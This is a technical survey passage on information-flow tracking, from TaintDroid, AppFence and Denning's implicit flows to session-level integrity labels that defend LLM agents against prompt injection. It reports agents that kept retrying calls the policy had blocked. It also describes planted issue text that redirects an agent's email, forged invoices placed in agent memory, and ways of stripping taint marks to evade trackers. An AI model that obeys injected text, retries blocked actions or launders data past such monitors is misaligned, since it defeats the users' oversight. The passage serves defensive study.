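TaintDroid stores a 32-bit set of marks beside each 32-bit variable, whether or not any mark is set, so the app pays for tracking even when it handles nothing private. In 2010 this added 4.4% to the memory used by a standard processor benchmark. The table gives the slowdowns that Enck and colleagues measured in the two versions of their work:

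| Task | 2010 paper (Android 2.1) | 2014 article (Android 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor benchmark | 14% | 32% |
| Passing messages between apps | 27% | 35% to 230% |
| Opening an app | 3% | 15% |
| Starting a phone call | 10% | 15% |
| Taking a picture | 29% | Under 1% |

The processor figure rose because Android 2.3 had a new compiler, which translated frequently used parts of an app into faster machine code. This removed much of the interpreter's work but not the work of updating marks, so tracking took a larger share of the time. With the compiler turned off, the slowdown was 18%. The message tests also differed in 2014, when the messages contained between 1 and 100 numbers and the largest slowed down most compared with ordinary Android.

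Few users would notice most of this slowdown. TaintDroid added under 30 milliseconds to the start of a call, while the phone network takes seconds to connect. Apps spend most of their time waiting for the user, and much of the heavy work, such as drawing the screen, happens in native code that TaintDroid doesn't slow down. The worst everyday case in the 2010 tests was taking a picture, which took half a second longer.

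### The IMSI problem

The researchers had to switch off tracking for the IMSI, a 15-digit number that identifies a subscriber to a mobile network. It consists of a country code, a network code and the subscriber's own number. Android reads it as one piece of text, so a mark on the IMSI applies to all three parts.

The subscriber's number is private, but Android uses the other two parts constantly as configuration settings. With the IMSI marked, over-tainting spread like this:

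1. Android takes the country code from the IMSI, and the code keeps the mark.
2. Android puts the code into a parcel with unrelated data.
3. The parcel's one set of marks now includes the IMSI mark, so everything the receiver takes out has it too.
4. The receiver puts some of that data into parcels of its own, and the mark spreads again.

The mark for the IMSI soon spread to so much data that it meant little. Without it, the researchers still caught two apps sending the IMSI, because the apps put it in the same transmission as the phone number and the SIM card's serial number, which TaintDroid was still tracking.

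By 2014 Enck and colleagues had built a version that tracked individual bytes in a message parcel. It attached a list of where each marked item started and how long it was, so marking a country code no longer marked the data around it. This made message passing 50% to 475% slower than on ordinary Android, depending on message size. They saw whole-message marks cause false alarms only with the IMSI, so they treated byte-level tracking as an option to turn on when needed.

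A shared mark therefore does the most harm when the marked item is sent along with everything else. Enck and colleagues could mark locations and phone numbers without trouble because few messages contained them, but the country code was sent almost everywhere.

### Blocking marked data: AppFence

TaintDroid only kept records, so a wrong mark caused nothing worse than a false alarm. *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* (Hornyack, Han and colleagues, 2011) tested what happened to apps when the phone acted on the marks. The paper's system, AppFence, gave users two ways to protect each kind of data. The first was to supply a harmless substitute, such as an empty contact list or a fixed location. For the phone's identifier, AppFence made up a different number for each app, so that advertisers couldn't use it to track a person across apps.

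The second way built on TaintDroid. The app received the real data, but AppFence discarded any outgoing transmission with a forbidden mark. It could make the transmission appear to have succeeded, or it could imitate the errors an app gets when the phone is in airplane mode.

The researchers wrote scripts that operated 50 popular apps the way a person would. They ran each script with and without AppFence and compared pictures of the screen side by side. They deliberately favoured apps that asked for many permissions, and chose only from apps that had sent private data in earlier tests. These are the results when they protected 12 kinds of data at once:

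| Effect on the app | Substitute data | Block marked data to any server | Block marked data to advertising and analytics servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 | 45 |
| Only the advertisements vanished | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| A secondary feature failed | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| The app stopped doing its main job | 8 | 13 | 1 |

Blocking marked data from going to any destination damaged 23 of the 50 apps, whether AppFence blocked silently or returned an error. Blocking only known advertising and analytics servers did almost no damage, but Hornyack and colleagues pointed out that an app could easily get around this by sending the data to its developer's server, which could then forward it.

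Some of the damage had little to do with private data. Many apps sent the phone's identifier when they opened and waited for a reply before doing anything else, so they stopped working when AppFence discarded the message. Others included the identifier in their login details, so their logins failed. Of the 43 apps that asked for access to the identifier, 16 were harmed when AppFence silently blocked messages containing it, but only six were harmed when it supplied a substitute. Those six were games, which still recorded high scores but could no longer combine a player's scores from different games. For the contact list, substitution harmed four of 14 apps and blocking harmed only two, because an app can't search contacts it never receives.

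Combining the two methods removed all the side effects in 66% of the apps. In the other 34%, a feature the user wanted required private data to leave the phone. AppFence marked individual variables, so coarse marking didn't cause this conflict. More precise marks would still show the location leaving the phone, and the app would still need to send it.

The tests had some limits. The average script ran for only three and a half minutes, and the researchers decided which features were secondary, though they chose the harsher category when in doubt. The apps' developers also had no reason to expect AppFence. An app could detect blocking by sending marked data over one connection and unmarked data over another, then checking which data reached its server. It could then refuse to work until the user turned the protection off.

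### Labels on whole phone processes

Four years before TaintDroid, Mulliner, Vigna and colleagues (2006), in *Using Labeling to Prevent Cross-Service Attacks Against Smart Phones*, put labels on whole processes. They wanted to stop an attacker from breaking into a phone over free Wi-Fi and making it call an expensive number that he owned. To show that such an attack was possible, they found a flaw in a file server for Windows phones and used it to make a phone dial.

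Their defence, a modified Linux kernel, labels a process with each network interface it has used. If LS(p) is the set of labels on process p, and L(i) is the label for interface i, then using the interface gives

LS(p) ← LS(p) ∪ L(i).

A process also picks up the labels of any file it opens, and passes its own labels to files it writes and processes it starts. A single rule then blocks the attack by preventing a process that has used a free wireless interface from using one that costs money. In a test on a handheld computer, the attack still took over a vulnerable server, but the kernel refused to open the telephone connection because the server had the Wi-Fi label.

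This is an integrity rule, and Mulliner and colleagues acknowledge that it draws on earlier ones. They compare their system to LOMAC and its low-water mark, and say theirs differs by distinguishing between kinds of network interface.

Like LOMAC, the system has difficulty with programs that need both sides. A phone program would lose the ability to make calls as soon as it connected to a Bluetooth headset. A web browser could pick up labels from its own saved pages and lose access to the network. Mulliner and colleagues dealt with such cases by exempting named programs from one or more labeling rules. In their sample policy for Windows phones, the file manager doesn't pass on labels, so copying a file with it produces a clean copy, much as a capture does in Perl. They concede that the system can't detect attacks on programs exempted to let them use both kinds of network.

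TaintDroid wouldn't have stopped the expensive call, because dialing sends no private data off the phone. It also relies on the app's code running in the interpreter, whereas the injected code in Mulliner's attack ran directly on the processor. A label on the process still applies to that code, because the kernel can enforce the label without tracking what the code does.

A process label, however, would have been little use in the study of 30 apps. Once an app read the user's location, every later connection it made would have had the location mark, including those that only fetched a picture. TaintDroid flagged 105 of 1,130 connections because it could distinguish those that sent marked data from those that didn't.

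The process labels made the kernel's work 10% to 26% slower in three tests, although Mulliner and colleagues described their prototype as far from optimal.

### After Android 4.3

The 2014 article calls TaintDroid an ongoing effort and lists versions for Android 2.1, 2.3, 4.1 and 4.3. Later that year, Android 5.0 replaced Dalvik with ART, which compiled apps into machine code when the user installed them. TaintDroid kept its variable marks inside Dalvik, so moving it to ART would have meant rebuilding its central part. This is probably why it didn't continue, although that is an inference from the dates and the design, not from any announcement.

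Other researchers had already reused or replaced parts of TaintDroid. According to Enck and colleagues, CleanOS modified it to securely delete private information from an app's memory. DroidScope tracked data in a simulated phone, where it could also examine attacks on the kernel but couldn't monitor a phone in everyday use. XManDroid, TrustDroid and Aquifer returned to coarser tracking, following data between apps but not inside them.

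## Influence that passes through decisions

TaintDroid follows a location reading when an app copies it, calculates with it or saves it. It loses the reading when the app only tests it and acts on the answer. Perl has the same gap. The smallest example needs one marked bit, x:

```
y = 0
if x = 1 then y = 1
```

A program sets y to 1 if x is 1 and leaves y at 0 if x is 0. y ends up equal to x, although the program never copies x and only stores constants that its author wrote. A stranger who chose x has therefore also chosen y, and if x is private, anyone who sees y knows it.

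Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, called this an implicit flow. An explicit flow to y occurs when the program runs an instruction, such as an assignment, that transfers information to y. An implicit flow occurs when a condition controls such an instruction, whether or not the instruction runs. When x is 0, the second assignment never happens, but anyone who reads y can still tell that x is 0. Denning thought this was the main difficulty in guaranteeing security, because a monitor has to account for operations that the program didn't carry out.

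A program can pass more than one bit through its branches. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) point out in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* that a branch with n cases carries log₂ n bits, so a branch with 256 cases carries a whole character, and repeating it in a loop can carry a file of any length.

### Three answers about y

| System | What carries the mark | Status of y |
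|---|---|---|
| Perl's taint mode | Each value | Clean |
| TaintDroid | Each variable | No marks |
| Low-water mark | The whole process | Low, like everything the process writes after reading x |

Perl and TaintDroid don't mark a variable that is assigned a constant, even when a test of marked data determines which constant it receives. The test result affects only which instruction runs next, and neither system marks that choice.

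Under the low-water-mark rule, the process drops to low when it reads x, before it can test x. It then can't write to a high file, whichever branch it takes, so it doesn't matter how y got its value. Denning argues more generally that if information can pass from a to b only by entering a process p and leaving it again, then checking a against p and p against b covers every route through the process, including those through decisions. She was describing systems in which a process's level is fixed, but the argument also holds when the level falls, provided the monitor compares levels at the time of the write.

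The rule covers only what happens inside the process. A high process might get information from how heavily a low process loads the machine, and Denning left such covert channels out of her model.

### A mark on the point of execution

Denning describes a design by Fenton, the Data Mark Machine, that keeps separate labels on values and still accounts for decisions. Every running program has a program counter, which records the instruction it has reached. Fenton gave the counter a label of its own. Writing il(pc) for that label, with low for untrusted as before, the machine works like this:

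1. When the program enters a branch that depends on a value c, the machine saves il(pc) and replaces it with min(il(pc), il(c)).
2. Inside the branch, every assignment counts il(pc) as one of its inputs. The program may set y from v₁ to vₙ only if il(y) ≤ min(il(v₁), …, il(vₙ), il(pc)).
3. When the program leaves the branch, the machine restores the saved label.

When one branch is nested inside another, the label reflects both conditions. The low-water-mark rule effectively uses the same label but omits step 3, since a process never gets its old level back.

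In Fenton's machine each variable has a fixed label. Suppose x is labeled low and y high. If x is 1, the program enters the branch, il(pc) falls to low, and the machine blocks `y = 1`, so y stays 0. If x is 0, the program skips the branch and y is also 0, so the stranger who chose x has no influence on y. According to Denning, Fenton proved that with fixed labels the machine needs to check only the assignments that run.

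The machine skips the forbidden assignment and carries on. If it instead stopped the program, as Perl does, the stop would depend on x, and anyone waiting for the program's next output would learn x when it didn't arrive.

### The branch that didn't run

Unlike Fenton's labels, the marks in Perl and TaintDroid change with a variable's contents. If we add Fenton's program-counter label to such a system, y is marked when x is 1, because the assignment copies the program counter's mark to y. When x is 0, the assignment doesn't run and y stays unmarked.

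That leaves half the flow uncaught, and a second variable is enough to hide the other half. This is an example from Cavallaro and colleagues, with the names changed:

```
a = 0; b = 0                        # 1
if x = 1 then a = 1 else b = 1      # 2
if a = 0 then y = 0                 # 3
if b = 0 then y = 1                 # 4
```

| After line | If x is 1 | If x is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a is 1 and marked, b is 0 and clean | a is 0 and clean, b is 1 and marked |
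| 3 | The program skips the assignment | y is 0 and clean |
| 4 | y is 1 and clean | The program skips the assignment |

In both runs, y equals x and has no mark, because the program sets y only after testing whichever variable stayed clean. The trick fails with Fenton's fixed labels. If a and b are both high, for instance, the machine blocks both assignments in line 2, and y ends up as 1 regardless of x.

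A system with changing marks could catch the trick by marking both a and b at line 2 in every run. But it would need to know what the program would have assigned in the branch it didn't take, and it can't learn that by watching the program run. Cavallaro and colleagues cite a proof that purely run-time tracking can't detect these flows.

Someone therefore has to analyse the code beforehand. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) has the compiler do this. For every `if`, the compiler collects the variables assigned in either branch and checks that the condition's label permits a flow to all of them. The paper's sample program reads 100 private numbers, each with a public flag, then adds up the numbers whose flag is set and counts them in a public variable. The compiler accepts the program because the flags are public. If they were private, it would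 reject the program, since the count would reveal how many flags were set.

The compiler's check is safe but also rejects harmless programs. Denning and Denning give the example `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y = z`. The assignment can never run, yet the compiler rejects the program if the policy forbids z from flowing to y. No compiler could get every case right, because some programs assign to y only if a certain calculation finishes, and no general method can predict whether a calculation will finish.

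The check also needs source code with declared labels, but most software reaches users as machine code. A machine-code program may not calculate where to write until it runs, and malware authors can scramble their code to defeat analysis. Cavallaro and colleagues thought accurate tracking of implicit flows was unlikely for most such programs.

### Input checks that taint

Even without the problem of untaken branches, a mark on the point of execution taints too much data. Cavallaro and colleagues describe a small weather or share-price program that downloads data and checks the first byte to see what type it is. It saves the data in `data.txt` if the byte is `t` and in `data.jpg` if it is `i`. The programmer chose both filenames, and the remote server can only select one. The execution-point mark still taints the filename, so a detector that looks for programs under outside control raises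 a false alarm.

Any check on input has the same structure, since the program tests the data and continues only if the test succeeds. In the untainting example from Perl's manual, the script copies the captured filename inside an `if` block. If Perl marked the point of execution, that whole block would depend on a tainted value, so the copied name would be tainted again and the usual way of removing a mark would stop working.

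In a program they trust, developers can handle this by manually adding an endorsement wherever a decision is harmless. That doesn't work when the program's author is the suspect, because he would endorse everything. Users can't add the endorsements themselves either, especially in machine code.

Enck and colleagues conceded that malicious apps can use implicit flows to get private data past TaintDroid. They wrote that tracking these flows fully would require analyzing each app's code. Since they couldn't restrict the language that existing apps used, the analysis would have to assume influence wherever it couldn't rule it out, which would cause "rampant overtainting". Other researchers had tried passing on marks only where a decision carries a lot of information, but Enck and colleagues doubted that this would be practical for phone apps handling data such as locations.

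In the 2010 paper, Enck and colleagues added that using implicit flows to avoid detection is itself a sign of malicious intent, and that automatic code analysis may well be able to find such use. This helps somewhat against clumsy malware, but ordinary apps also make decisions based on private data. A weather app can legitimately show a different picture in each country, and an analysis tool would have to distinguish it from an app that uses the same kind of branch to leak the user's country.

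### Getting past TaintDroid on purpose

In 2013 Sarwar, Mehani and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Dynamic Taint Analysis*, tested how hard it was to evade TaintDroid in practice. Their app, ScrubDroid, took private data, removed its taint marks and sent it to a server. They ran it on an emulator and on real phones, using versions of TaintDroid for Android 2.3 to 4.1.1. The private data was either the phone's 15-digit identifier or a five-second sound recording of about 11 kilobytes.

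For each method, the app sent a harmless item, then the private one, then another harmless one. The last step was there to catch false alarms that the private item had caused. As a baseline, the researchers also sent private data directly and by way of a file, and TaintDroid flagged both. These are the results for the methods designed to evade it:

| Class | How the data loses its mark | Methods tested | Flagged |
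|---|---|---|---|
| Control dependence | The app tests the data and rebuilds it from clean constants | 3 | 0 |
| Subversion of benign code | A trusted system program handles the data outside the interpreter and hands it back | 2 | 0 |
| Side channels | The app stores the data in something TaintDroid doesn't mark, such as the length of a file | 7 | 0, or 1 in a later version |

The exception in the last row used a route through memory that Enck and colleagues had already listed as a gap. The October 2012 release of TaintDroid missed it. A later revision caught it but over-tainted, also flagging the harmless item that followed.

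Evasion was also fast. Sending the phone's identifier directly took 3.5 milliseconds on average, and the simplest control-dependence method took 9.6. The same method sent the recording in 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.36 for sending it directly. Some side channels were too slow for the recording, but even the slowest sent the identifier in about a second.

The study shows that anyone could evade TaintDroid with a few lines of code. It doesn't show that any app on the market did, and the 30-app test suggests that many developers in 2010 weren't trying to, since they sent locations to advertisers openly. Sarwar and colleagues expected that closing the gaps would cause an unacceptable loss of function in systems that block marked data, such as AppFence. They didn't measure this, but AppFence could already damage many apps without any extra marks.

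### Marks that pass through pointers

A related dispute concerns pointers, numbers that tell a program where in memory to find something. Under pointer tainting, a value the program fetches through a marked pointer gets the mark too, even if the value was clean. TaintDroid's rule for looking up characters in a table is a limited form of pointer tainting.

In 2009 Slowinska and Bos argued that pointer tainting has serious, inherent faults, both missing attacks and raising false alarms. TaintDroid's 2014 article cites one hazard from their work. Programs find their working variables through a number called the stack pointer, and if that number is marked as tainted by mistake, the marks spread explosively. Enck and colleagues avoided this by tracking variables in Android's interpreter instead of raw memory.

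*Tainting is not pointless* (2010) argues that the critics confused two uses of the technique, and that many of their objections apply only to analysing malware, not to protecting a program against memory corruption. In a memory corruption attack, an attacker sends malformed data that overwrites part of the program's memory, so the program is trusted and only its input is hostile.

### Honest programs and hostile ones

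Cavallaro and colleagues likewise say that taint tracking is robust for protecting trusted software but can be evaded in many ways when the software itself may be malicious. The tracker ignores implicit flows in both cases, but a malware author can add as many as he needs. Someone attacking a trusted program can use only the decisions its programmer wrote, which usually have a few harmless outcomes.

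So value tracking works when the data is untrusted but the programmer isn't trying to evade the tracking, as in a Perl script that serves strangers. It fails when the program may be malicious too. Even a well-meaning programmer can accidentally remove the marks as thoroughly as ScrubDroid did, by converting characters with a long chain of `if` statements, one per letter.

A benign program can also share its memory with a malicious one. Cavallaro and colleagues describe a browser plug-in that changes an unmarked variable that determines what the browser sends, so the browser sends private data that the plug-in never touches. In another attack, the plug-in and the browser race to write to the same memory location, which ends up holding the plug-in's data with the browser's clean mark.

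Cavallaro and colleagues found only one way to close the gaps in tracking a stand-alone hostile program, which was to treat everything it writes as untrusted, and as private if it has read anything private. They note that fine-grained tracking then has no advantage over marking the whole process, which is roughly where LOMAC started. The assumption is also nearly useless for their task of recognising programs that take orders from a remote attacker, because every program that uses the network would look like one. They hoped that measuring how many bits a program leaks might clear honest programs that leak very little.

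### What a model resembles after reading an injection

Cavallaro and colleagues wrote about malware, so applying their result to a language model takes a further argument. A model that reads a stranger's issue at first seems more like an honest program than like malware, because the developer chose the model and the stranger supplied only text.

But an honest program is safe to track because its author fixed its decisions before the attacker's data arrived. A model's decisions aren't written out in advance for a developer to inspect. If it obeys a planted instruction, the stranger's text determines which tool it calls next and what it puts in each argument. Suppose the issue persuades the model to send the summary to Ben instead of Ana, and both addresses are in the user's own address book. The stranger chose the recipient, but a tracker that followed only copied text would not flag Ben's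 address, because it comes from a trusted source and appears nowhere in the issue.

The closest match in the malware paper to a model that follows injected text is an interpreter. Cavallaro and colleagues point out that an attacker could distribute a program containing a small interpreter and send the harmful instructions later, as data. The interpreter would arouse little suspicion, since document viewers contain interpreters too. Tracking values inside it would achieve little, because the data it reads is in effect the program. Injected text acts on a model in much the same way, but the model's developer, unlike the attacker, never meant it to run strangers' instructions.

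Searching the model's output for pieces of the untrusted text wouldn't help much either. One detector that Cavallaro and colleagues discuss treated an output as tainted if it shared a long enough stretch with an input, and its designers knew that simple encoding would defeat it. A model's ordinary paraphrasing would defeat it too.

The safe approach is therefore to treat a model like a hostile program and assume that everything it writes depends on everything it has read, as FIDES already does. When a model ignores planted instructions, as in the AgentDojo runs by Zhou and colleagues, it behaves like an honest program, and this assumption taints more of its output than necessary. But software outside the model can't reliably detect when this happens.

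Value tracking can work in the code around the model, because a developer wrote that code and the stranger can't change it, but it still misses influence that passes through decisions. If the user says to email Ana only if the issue reports a security hole, and ordinary code tests the condition, the email depends on the stranger's text the way y depends on x. For this reason, some agents that carry out a plan written in advance keep a mark on the execution point. If the model tests the condition itself, there is no separate branch, so only the whole context can be marked.

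## Marking a whole agent session

Anything in a language model's context may affect what it writes, so the simplest safe rule keeps one label for the whole session. Biba's low-water-mark rule fits this case with little change. The subject is the session, meaning the model together with its context. The session reads something when the software adds a tool result to the context, and it modifies something when it makes a consequential call, such as a payment. If il(ctx) is the context's integrity level and m is a new message, the rule is:

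1. **Reading.** When m enters the context, il'(ctx) = min(il(ctx), il(m)).
2. **Acting.** The software makes a consequential call only if il(ctx) is high.

Someone has to decide which calls are consequential. In their tests, Costa and colleagues required a trusted context for actions such as sending money, changing a password, deleting an email and sharing a file.

### The basic planner

FIDES can hide tool results from the main model by storing them in variables. Costa and colleagues compared it with a simpler agent, the basic planner, which shows the model everything. The basic planner keeps the conversation and a single label for it:

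1. It adds each new message to the conversation, whether that is the user's request, a tool result or the model's own reply.
2. It changes the label to ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ ℓₘ, where ℓ is the old label and ℓₘ is the new message's label.
3. It sends the conversation to the model, and the model's reply gets the label ℓ′.
4. If the reply is a tool call, the call and every argument in it get the reply's label.
5. If the call satisfies the policy, the software runs the tool. The result's label combines the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

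The join, written ⊔, gives the lowest label at or above both inputs. Since FIDES puts trusted (T) below untrusted (U), joining T and U gives U, the same result as Biba's minimum. Reversing Biba's order is convenient because FIDES also tracks secrecy, with public below secret, so one join can combine both kinds of label. The result has the trust level of the least trusted input and the secrecy level of the most secret one.

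Because of step 5, a session can't regain its trusted label by consulting a trusted source. Suppose the agent looks up Ana in the user's address book after reading a stranger's issue. The entry comes back untrusted, since the stranger's text may have affected which entry the agent asked for. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so a note saved by this session will demote a later session that reads it. Biba's low-water mark for objects is similar, except that an object's level can only fall. In FIDES, a trusted session can restore the note's label by replacing its contents.

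The policy permits a consequential call only if the call and its arguments are all trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "trusted action" policy. The basic planner gives a call and its arguments the same label, so the policy only needs to check whether the context was still trusted when the model proposed the call.

The scale can have more than two levels. Costa and colleagues also describe an integrity label that lists everyone who might have written a piece of data, and joining two labels merges their lists. A company could then let an agent update a shared calendar after it reads colleagues' messages but not after it reads an outsider's.

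### The email to Ana

Here is the example of the issue and the email, with one label for the session and the trusted action policy on sending email:

| What happens | Context afterwards |
|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to read the newest issue and email a summary to Ana | Trusted |
| The model asks for the issue, and the software agrees because reading is not consequential | Trusted |
| The issue arrives from the public tracker | Untrusted |
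| The model writes a summary and proposes an email to Ana | Untrusted |
| The software refuses to send the email | Untrusted |

This is self-revocation, the problem behind LOMAC's empty screen after `ps auxw | less`, but the agent at least finds out what went wrong. The software used by Costa and colleagues reports the refusal to the model as the result of its tool call, so the model can try something else or explain the problem to the user. But in most of the failed runs Kolluri and colleagues observed, the agent kept trying actions that the policy blocked.

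The order of steps matters, as it did for Biba's subject S1. If the user had also asked the agent to pay a bill, the agent could have paid it before reading the issue but not after. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent whose tool descriptions include each tool's policy, so the model can plan around the restrictions. Reordering the steps doesn't help with the summary, though, because the agent can't write it without reading the issue.

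In their experiments, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for email. An untrusted session could send a message only if the message contained no untrusted link and all its recipients were allowed to read the contents. Ana would get her summary under this policy, because the issue is public. The planted request to send the user's invoices to an outside address would fail, because the invoices are private. But the stranger could still make the agent send Ana a false report in the user's name.

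### Why everything gets the mark

A session label is sound, meaning that it never misses an untrusted influence on a consequential call. Each reply depends on the model, which the attacker can't change, and on the context. If the context is still trusted, no untrusted message has entered it, so an attacker's text can't have affected the reply. This holds however the model works internally. The label also catches the implicit flows that Perl and TaintDroid miss, because the model's decisions come from the same labeled context as its words.

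As with Biba's theorem, the labels on incoming data have to be right, and the software has to check every consequential call.

A finer label would require knowing which parts of the context affected a reply. *ClawMMU* dismisses this for the decision to call a tool, because the software would have to interpret the content and how the model reasons about it. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the messages that influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone. A running program can't be made to forget a file it has read, but a model's only information about a session is what the software sends it each time. If the software leaves out the issue, the new reply can't copy from it. However, the software examines the full context to choose what to leave out, so the issue could still influence the reply through that choice.

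The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. One attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used, plants text telling a travel assistant to recommend a particular place. Their policies don't stop this, because the agent only writes an answer. They point out that the answer still has an untrusted label, which the software could show to the user.

### With and without Biba

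Only some of the researchers who use this rule cite Biba. Zhou and colleagues do, as does *ClawMMU*, which applies the rule to stored memory rather than the session. *ClawMMU* counts the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, so everything the model saves stays untrusted until the owner approves it. When the agent makes a call, *ClawMMU* mostly checks where each argument came from rather than what the session has read. It credits two later operating systems, HiStar and Flume, for the principle that only an owner can raise data's authority.

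The basic planner is closer to Biba's original rule than *ClawMMU* is, but Costa and colleagues don't cite him. They take their ordered labels from Denning's 1976 paper and from later work on programming languages. Kolluri and colleagues also credit Denning, as do Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *SPIDES*, which describes an agent for web browsers. The agent's context label starts out trusted and drops when the model sees untrusted content, and every call the model proposes gets that label. These researchers could easily have reached the low-water mark without Biba, because in Denning's approach a result takes the combined label of its inputs, and a language model's input is its whole context.

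Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) interpret several existing agent defences through Biba's model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. On this interpretation, reading untrusted data lowers the LLM's integrity, and the LLM can then no longer authorise a high-integrity action unless a trusted channel endorses it. They offer this as a way to compare systems, not as a discovery. They think RTBAS, which checks labels before tool calls, enforces the same rule, though they acknowledge that it doesn't mention Biba. Their account of Biba's reading rule merges strict integrity, which forbids reading lower-integrity data, with the low-water mark, the policy that agents with a session label follow.

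### Starting again or asking the user

Biba's only way to restore a demoted subject was to reinitialise it, which for an agent means starting a new session. That works if the user's next task has nothing to do with the issue, but it doesn't get the summary to Ana, because the new session would have to read the issue again.

The comparison fails when something from the old session reaches the new one without a label. In Biba's system every file had a level, so a new subject would be demoted if it read what the old one had left behind. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep summaries and notes between sessions, and according to *ClawMMU* they don't track where these came from. The paper gives the example of an agent that summarises a forged invoice saying to use a certain bank account for all future payments. Weeks later, another session reads the summary and pays the attacker. The user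 can also paste the issue into a new session, where it would get a trusted label because Costa and colleagues normally treat user messages as trusted.

Asking the user to approve a blocked call resembles LOMAC's exceptions for programs such as `sshd`, since both permit something the rule would otherwise refuse. But Fraser chose LOMAC's trusted programs in advance, and they kept their level whatever they read. A user approves one call, and the context stays untrusted, so the agent has to ask again before the next blocked call. Each mistake therefore does less damage, but the user has to pay attention every time. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. They also note that an attacker may try to manipulate what the request shows. They suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, but leave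 the design for later work.

LOMAC's `lup`, which let an administrator copy a low file into the high part of the system, is closer to endorsement. Before Prudentia's main model reads untrusted text, the agent can ask the user to endorse it. If the user agrees, the text becomes trusted and doesn't lower the context. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential call. The user can either endorse the email once or approve each of the ten calls.

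The single endorsement saves effort but gives less protection. With ten approvals the user sees each action before it happens, whereas an endorsement covers whatever the model then does with the email. If the email contains a hidden eleventh instruction that the user missed, the trusted action policy won't stop the model from following it. Files copied with `lup` had the same weakness.

### Measured costs

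Costa and colleagues tested the basic planner on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, set in four simulated environments. The table gives the percentage of tasks the planner completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The software blocked any call that broke the policy, and no user could approve it.

| Environment | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, with checks | o1, no checks | o1, with checks |
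|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |

The two models completed exactly the same share of banking tasks with the checks on, which suggests that the limit came from the rule rather than the models' abilities. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but after reading the file, the agent can't schedule a payment. This is a hard case for any taint rule because the user wants the agent to take instructions from a document. On Slack, even channel names counted as untrusted, so listing them lowered the context. Travel lost little because many of its tasks need only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted session.

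These figures depend on the researchers' choices. They labeled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every email body was untrusted, whoever sent it. A real system could trust some authenticated senders and block less. However, the looser policy on messages let through some messages that the trusted action policy would have blocked.

With GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against the basic planner without the checks, and none succeeded with them. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded some successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues reviewed these and didn't count them as real injections. In some cases the software had refused the call and the benchmark had counted the attempt anyway. In others the policy allowed the action because it leaked nothing, as when the agent created a calendar event with no guests.

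The table compares the rule with an agent that has no checks and never asks permission. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because many real agents already ask before doing anything consequential. They therefore measured how many of these requests a taint rule makes unnecessary. For a set of n tasks, they define

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / n.

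TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent completes entirely on its own. They also counted all the approvals needed across the completed tasks. These are the averages on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the session, asks only when a call breaks the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
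| FIDES, which can hide untrusted results | 18.8 | 50.1% |

The session label removed a third of the approval requests, and the agent completed as many tasks as before when approvals were allowed. The rule therefore seems useful compared with having the agent always ask, though it is more burdensome than letting the agent act freely.

No real users took part in this test. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve these calls when the task succeeded and stop any that came from an attack. They left out failed runs, in which agents often repeated refused calls, so a real user would probably see more requests than the table shows.

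The session label saved no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. The agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated Reddit or GitLab site. It didn't need to read what other people had written there, but the page put their text into its context along with the buttons. After that, Kolluri and colleagues report, every tool call needed approval. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and the researchers classed both as consequential on these sites. LOMAC also demoted a web browser as soon as its first data arrived, but a demoted browser could still show pages and save downloads, which was most of its job.

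Zverev and colleagues ask website operators to label the parts of each page separately, so that an agent on a shopping site could trust the shop's own text but not customer reviews. This would require many operators to cooperate.

### "Unusable"

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), who propose an operating system for agents called *AgentKernel*, call session-level taint sound but "unusable" because of how it affects what an agent remembers afterwards. If a session contains a public user preference, a private email and an extract from a web page, and everything saved from it gets a single label, even the preference is marked as both untrusted and secret.

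Zou and colleagues propose labeling each saved item instead of the whole session. The software divides the conversation into segments by source, works out which segments support the item, and searches for the least restrictive label that still keeps the item valid. They admit that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between segments, and an item may then get a more trusted label than it should. A session label avoids this risk, but they accept the risk for usability and rely on separate limits on tools to contain the damage.

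When a session label decides which calls an agent may make, "unusable" is a fair description of the results on WASP and nearly so for Slack. It is too strong for travel, or for users whose agent would otherwise ask them about everything. A session label does the most harm when untrusted text arrives early and most later steps are consequential.

Marking the whole session also doesn't require the model to do anything new. FIDES requires a model to work with text that it can't see, which GPT-4o often did badly. With checks on, FIDES completed only 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 73% for the basic planner. With o1, the figures were 68% and 75%.

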